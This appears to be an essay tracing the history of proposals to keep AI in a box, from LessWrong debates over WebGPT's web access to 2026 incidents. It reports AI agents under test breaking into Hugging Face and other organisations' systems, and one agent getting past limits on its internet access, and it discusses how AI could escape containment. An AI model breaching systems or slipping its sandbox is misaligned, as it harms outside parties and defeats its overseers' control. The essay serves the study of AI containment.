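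### Isolation in testing, agents on the market

By 2026, AI companies routinely sold agents that browse the web, write and run software, and use other programs for customers. That April, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that the company's goal was to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", which is closer to its founding statement than to the Charter's talk of benefits. He called the company's worry about releasing GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited the episode with leading it to iterative deployment. He did not consider deployment a sufficient safety strategy, and he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to limit users' freedom in order to make society more resilient. In another statement, OpenAI said it wanted the world to be able to slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary.

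The laboratories still relied on isolation when they tested and trained their models, and in 2026 that isolation failed publicly. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives OpenAI's account of the attack, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

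OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that after another agent got past limits on its internet access during training in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. These pauses are good evidence that both companies thought training and testing required some isolation, although they were selling agents that customers connected to the internet every day.

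## What researchers said when language models gained web access

In December 2021, soon after OpenAI announced WebGPT, its language model with a text-based browser, a user of the discussion site LessWrong asked whether the company had let GPT-3 out of the box. The user considered contact with the open internet "the common standard" for being out of the box and asked what people should learn from it.

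One commenter answered that OpenAI existed to advance AI's capabilities, and that its AGI was contained only because it hadn't built one yet. Another concluded that the organisations likely to build AGI don't practise boxing, and that people who discuss boxing should admit this. A third pointed out that limiting the browser to following links was weaker protection than it seemed. Requesting a page is supposed to change nothing on a website, but many sites carry out actions when somebody follows a link. Web browsers cut back on loading links in advance because doing so was accidentally logging users out, deleting files and banning people.

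So the questioner still had a working definition of isolation, but two of the people who answered thought nobody should have expected OpenAI to respect it. A few forum users can't represent a field, but better-placed people had much the same argument the following year.

### Hilton's case for letting a model browse

Jacob Hilton, one of the lead researchers on WebGPT, explained its motivation in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He wanted to build language models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods", meaning claims that are unacceptably likely to be false when the model should have been able to tell. *AI safety concepts writeup WebGPT*, an explanatory article for newcomers, quotes his longer-term worry that AI systems might end up "deliberately trying to trick us". Web access helped people supervise the model because they could check the sources it quoted.

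Hilton meant this work as practice for aligning AGI, so he copied features of the larger problem, including Christiano's competitiveness requirement. A truthful model had to be about as good as the best other models of its time, because an aligned AGI would need to be competitive too. Hilton thought the research would be most valuable if takeoff was slow and if developers built transformative AI with techniques resembling modern deep learning. Prosaic alignment makes the same assumptions. The project, which gave a model a browser, is therefore the most direct link between the writing of 2016–2019 and tool use, though it was the work of one small team that Christiano advised.

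Hilton also answered the objection that such research would encourage people to let AI out of the box. His argument has three steps:

1. As AI becomes more capable, it needs less access to the world to cause harm.
2. A restriction therefore has to be severe to make people meaningfully safer.
3. Severe restrictions impose large costs on research, which are hard to justify.

He added that experiments with weak models reveal problems while little is at stake, and give organisations practice at assessing risks. He acknowledged a possible gap in his case, which was that there might be a period when AI can do serious damage but cannot yet break out of a sandbox, and careless habits formed earlier would make that period more dangerous. He didn't find this persuasive, but asked to hear a better version. He also suggested thinking carefully before training models on tasks that require real-world side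 effects.

The second step is doubtful. If strong models need little access to cause harm, weaker ones need more, so a moderate restriction could still stop the weaker ones. Hilton's argument works best if models go quickly from being harmless to being able to escape.

### The argument of August 2022

In August 2022, Hilton posted on LessWrong about what he considered misconceptions about OpenAI. He estimated that it had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. A critic, apparently Oliver Habryka, disputed the alignment figure and called WebGPT one of the most harmful projects OpenAI had worked on, judging by its likely effects. Habryka was the LessWrong curator who had promoted Shah's summary of Drexler's report in 2019.

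Habryka did not think that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous in itself. He objected to the direction of the research, which he described as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet". He expected such training to reward a model for pursuing goals in a setting where its actions could have many permanent side effects and would be very hard to supervise. WebGPT's main models did not use reinforcement learning. He thought OpenAI should lead by doing the obvious things to keep an AI safe, "which will hopefully include boxing it". He took Hilton to be admitting that even slight access would be dangerous, but refusing to restrict access because doing so was inconvenient.

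Christiano, who had left OpenAI by then, defended the project. He thought most of the danger came from models that deceive people or optimise in ways people don't understand, and that making models smarter brought this danger closer. He therefore argued that people should want "dumber models doing more useful things". A model without a browser is less useful, he reasoned, so its developers have to compensate by making it more intelligent.

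This trade-off can be written down, in symbols that are not Christiano's. Suppose that a model with a browser becomes dangerous at capability c₁, and a model without one at a higher level, c₂. Suppose also that a model without a browser has to be more capable by an amount d to do the same work. Removing the browser then leaves a wider margin of safety only if

c₂ − c₁ > d

For example, models might become dangerous at a capability of 100 with a browser and 105 without one, while a job might require 80 with a browser or 90 without. The browsing model would then have a safety margin of 20, and the restricted model only 15. If the restriction kept models safe up to 120, the restricted model would have the wider margin, at 30. Christiano thought the two danger thresholds were close together, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous online would very likely find some other way to cause harm.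 Nobody in the discussion measured any of these quantities.

Another commenter argued that intelligence has many parts and can't be measured on a single scale, so the main use of a box might be to control which parts an AI acquires. People might prefer a system that is brilliant at its task but ignorant of anything it could use against them. Drexler had proposed limiting what components know for the same reason. Habryka similarly thought restrictions would help early on by making it harder for an AI to understand the outside world or learn to manipulate people.

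Christiano also opposed a general rule against web access, which he thought was "probably net negative". He argued that if people believed boxed AI was much safer, they might build smart, unaligned systems and rely on the box, and then a single leak would be catastrophic. He compared the rule to making sure all one's knives are plastic when the real task is to build an AI that wouldn't stab anyone.

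In 2016 he argued that restricted AI would lose to its competitors, but he did not advise against restricting it. Here he advised against one common restriction because he thought it did more harm than good. He still saw some value in better security generally and in other forms of boxing, especially ones that depended on details of the training set-up. His statement is strong evidence that he had withdrawn part of the old recommendation, but it dates from after language models got browsers.

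He said that while the WebGPT team was considering the risks, he had told them the case for concern was very weak, so his view was not an excuse made up afterwards. When asked for details, he described informal discussions he had taken part in, but said he could not remember which came early in the project and which came just before publication. He believed OpenAI would probably have dropped the project if the arguments against it had been stronger, but called this a guess.

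Christiano and Habryka also gave very different numbers. Christiano said he would think differently if WebGPT accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka suggested 1%, because he estimated that the project used 4–5% of the research staff (six or seven people, by Hilton's figures). Christiano answered that the direct risk came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and releasing them to the public. He accepted that a project's share of the company's activity was a better guide to indirect effects, such as helping OpenAI raise money.

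### Did the plans depend on a box?

The argument then turned to whether alignment plans relied on isolation, and Habryka thought many did. As he understood them, developers would box unaligned AI systems and use them for alignment research while the systems were still too weak to break out. This was the dangerous period Hilton had described, and Habryka thought most prosaic alignment research depended on it.

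Christiano denied that this was the main plan. He believed that all the reasonable approaches tried to avoid having an AI that wanted to kill its owners in the first place, but differed in how well they would succeed. He thought most organisations hoped that AI able to greatly improve the situation would arrive before AI able to defeat everyone.

A second commenter, apparently Rohin Shah, who by then worked at DeepMind, called it "wildly off" to say that the laboratories relied on boxing. He had trouble naming anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who was interested in extensive boxing, though he admitted that he didn't know those companies' staff very well. He said that a small minority at DeepMind thought about it, but he doubted that even they considered it a major part of their plan. He suspected that Habryka thought the laboratories' alignment methods would obviously fail, and so assumed that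 the methods' inventors thought so too and were relying on boxing instead.

Habryka offered three pieces of evidence. A recent OpenAI post on alignment said that AI systems "don't need unrestricted access to the internet" to do alignment research. He also remembered the researcher Carl Shulman proposing, in a conversation, to box AI systems, give them no lasting memory and make them compete with one another while they helped with alignment. Finally, he cited an essay by Buck Shlegeris that described an AI gaining control of its own data centre as the typical catastrophe.

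Shah read the OpenAI passage differently. He guessed that the company wanted to isolate its systems during training so that they would turn out aligned, and could give them internet access when it deployed them. The passage supports either interpretation, since OpenAI wrote that the AI doesn't need internet access but didn't describe what would happen if the AI had it.

Christiano granted that some people had plans like the one Habryka attributed to Shulman, but thought a box contributed little even to those. He argued that helping to improve other AI would give an AI far better opportunities to cause trouble than a web browser would. In his view, a revolt would be difficult mostly because other AI systems would be present. Drexler had also expected people to use AI systems to check one another, and on both men's views this protection did not depend on a working box.

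Near the end, Shah noticed that he and Habryka had been answering different questions. Habryka was making a claim about the laboratories' plans, and Shah about what the planners believed. Both could be right, because a team may sincerely expect its training method to produce an aligned AI and keep a sandbox only as a backup. If the method fails, everyone's safety still depends on the sandbox. Habryka's question is better for judging how dangerous the plans were, but the planners' beliefs matter more for learning what the field assumed, and Shah and Christiano were in a better position to know those beliefs.

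### How good the witnesses were

Neither side was neutral. Hilton worked for the company he was describing, and Christiano had helped suggest the project he was defending. The two also had ties to each other, as Christiano had commented on Hilton's earlier post, and Hilton later joined the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded. Their critics could be hostile, and one rewrote Hilton's article as a tobacco company's statement about its commitment to health. Another participant was troubled by agreements that he said stopped people from criticising OpenAI, because even knowledgeable people bound by them would stay out of such discussions.

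The researchers were also describing 2022 rather than 2019. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so the absence of boxing enthusiasts there is not evidence about the period when Christiano and Drexler were developing their views. But Shah's account does fit the technical papers of 2016–2019, whose methods did not require AI systems to be isolated while in use.

Habryka admitted in passing that he was "honestly a bit surprised" to learn how far people he knew, and believed to be motivated mainly by safety, had driven the WebGPT project. This is his most useful testimony, and it is more credible than a claim to have foreseen everything, because people have little reason to invent a mistaken expectation of their own. He had evidently assumed that researchers who cared about safety would want to keep models like this off the internet. At least one well-connected person in the field therefore still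 agreed with the recommendation in 2022, and thought that others like him did too.

He did not assume that laboratories would follow it. He said he had predicted the behaviour of most people at OpenAI better by supposing they wanted to do impressive things with AI, sometimes with a thin layer of safety on top. Chalmers had earlier expressed similar scepticism about developers.

One participant pointed out that Facebook's work on models that search the internet had come out about six months before WebGPT. Another replied, "I did not know!" and argued that Facebook's model was less worrying because it could not click on links or choose among many commands. If people in AI safety had been watching for the first language model to gain internet access, this second participant would probably have heard about Facebook's model sooner.

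### "No one ever said 'this needs to happen'"

After the WebGPT argument, a newcomer to the subject asked on LessWrong why people had given up on containing AI. He accepted that a superintelligence would almost certainly escape, but thought people could still handicap it. He wrote that the chess program Stockfish would beat him every time even without its queen, but that he could usually beat it if it also lost its rooks.

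A commenter recalled in reply that Yudkowsky had argued that nobody could contain an AGI and had played his AI-box game to prove it. After that, by this account, people mostly stopped discussing boxes and nobody pressed OpenAI or DeepMind to use them. The commenter regretted this and thought the community was too dismissive of partial solutions. If the community had asked for boxing, the commenter argued, laboratories might at least have had to explain their precautions, for example by showing that a model ran on a sealed virtual machine and could only read web pages.

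Someone else called this history inaccurate. He wrote that people broadly agreed a box would not hold increasingly capable AI for long, but had not agreed on whether to use one anyway in the hope of gaining a few months or years. The first account had merged these two questions. He thought it reasonable to keep AI off the internet and cited the recent WebGPT discussion in support, so he may have been Habryka or one of his allies.

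The complaint came up again in 2023, after Microsoft connected a language model to Bing and OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT. In a LessWrong user's comic account of the history, optimists propose keeping AI in a box, Yudkowsky persuades them that it won't work, and twenty years later they decide not to bother with one, which astonishes the safety researchers. The user agreed with Yudkowsky's argument but thought it strange to complain about the result when nobody had ever demanded anything else. If researchers had campaigned for boxing, the plugins might have come out a year or two later, or not at all.

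Babcock and colleagues had asked for containment during testing, and the WebGPT team itself had urged more caution with stronger models, so the claim that nobody asked is literally false. But neither amounted to a campaign. Christiano's side of the 2022 argument supports the weaker complaint that nobody had made a prominent case for keeping AI off the internet. He asked whether Habryka had a link to anyone arguing that this would be useful for safety, and if he did not know of such a case after more than a decade of work on alignment, it cannot have been prominent.

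Another participant said in 2023 that he had proposed a more concrete plan the year before. Developers would train a general AI on data with no information about humans or computers, run it in a sandbox, and sell the games and artwork it produced after checking them for hidden dangers. Meanwhile, alignment researchers could study the AI. The safety researchers he spoke to told him the plan sounded risky and would fail against extremely superhuman AI. A few months later, he wrote, they found it reasonable compared with what companies were doing. One reader doubted the plan because an AI might infer from the remaining data that humans and computers exist. Another doubted that pressure would have achieved much, because companies like OpenAI wanted the most capable systems possible.

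Both the commenter in 2022 and the comedy's writer attributed the decline of boxing to Yudkowsky's older argument that a box would not contain an AI. Neither mentioned competition between developers or an economy full of AI services, the reasons given in the account that begins with Christiano and Drexler. If they were right, much of the community had lost interest in isolation well before 2016, and the writers on prosaic alignment were addressing people who already expected little from it.

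But their memories were unreliable on details. The commenter who answered the newcomer warned that he was relying on memory, then said the AI-box game had taken place on LessWrong 10 or 15 years earlier. The first two games took place in 2002, seven years before LessWrong opened. Such accounts are better evidence of what people in 2022 and 2023 believed about their past than of when anyone changed their mind.

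### "Rather quaint"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* for an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence. They recall that about fifteen years earlier, sceptics used to object that nobody would be foolish enough to give an AI much freedom. They say the idea that laboratories might keep advanced AI in a box now "seems rather quaint", because companies connect their models to the internet, to people's email and to anything else that makes them more profitable.

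In Yudkowsky's account, it was sceptics about AI risk who predicted isolation, not safety researchers. He has an obvious interest in remembering it that way, since it makes his opponents wrong, but his account is consistent with older records. He was arguing against people who advocated keeping AI in a box in 2002, and Chalmers recommended isolation without predicting it.

Researchers' old reply was that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that whatever lets people benefit from it also lets it do harm, even if it isn't persuasive. If an AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and people hope to get new technology from it, Alice will have to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand, and the AI will be acting through her. This argument applies to an AI that designs machinery nobody can check, but much less to one whose answers people can verify, such as a program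 that writes mathematical proofs.

Christiano argued in 2016 that a company with a tightly restricted AI would lose to somebody more reckless. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument, although they disagree with him about much else in alignment.

The supplement says that AI systems do not get internet access during training, but WebGPT had it. Yudkowsky also describes an AI-box game in which his opponent risked $20 and he risked nothing. In the two 2002 games, he was the one who had promised to pay if he lost, so he may be describing a later game or misremembering an early one.

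After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people began arguing again about how to confine AI systems. In one online discussion, a commenter compared OpenAI's test to locking an expert lockpicker in a room full of practice locks and being surprised when he opens the door. Commenters said the weak point was a route OpenAI had left through its firewall so that the agents could install software. Several wanted laboratories to test hacking ability only on machines that had no wired or wireless connection to the internet and stored all the necessary software locally. One thought a perfect sandbox was possible in principle, because every escape exploits some check that a programmer left out. Others would trust only complete disconnection or constant monitoring by people ready to shut the system down.

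The commenters were blog readers, and few claimed any expertise, so their comments show little about what AI safety researchers thought. They asked for isolation during testing, much as Babcock and colleagues had ten years earlier, but hardly any of them proposed it for ordinary use. One commenter who wanted stronger safeguards noted that he used chatbots as research assistants and needed them to search the web, which a secure sandbox would prevent.
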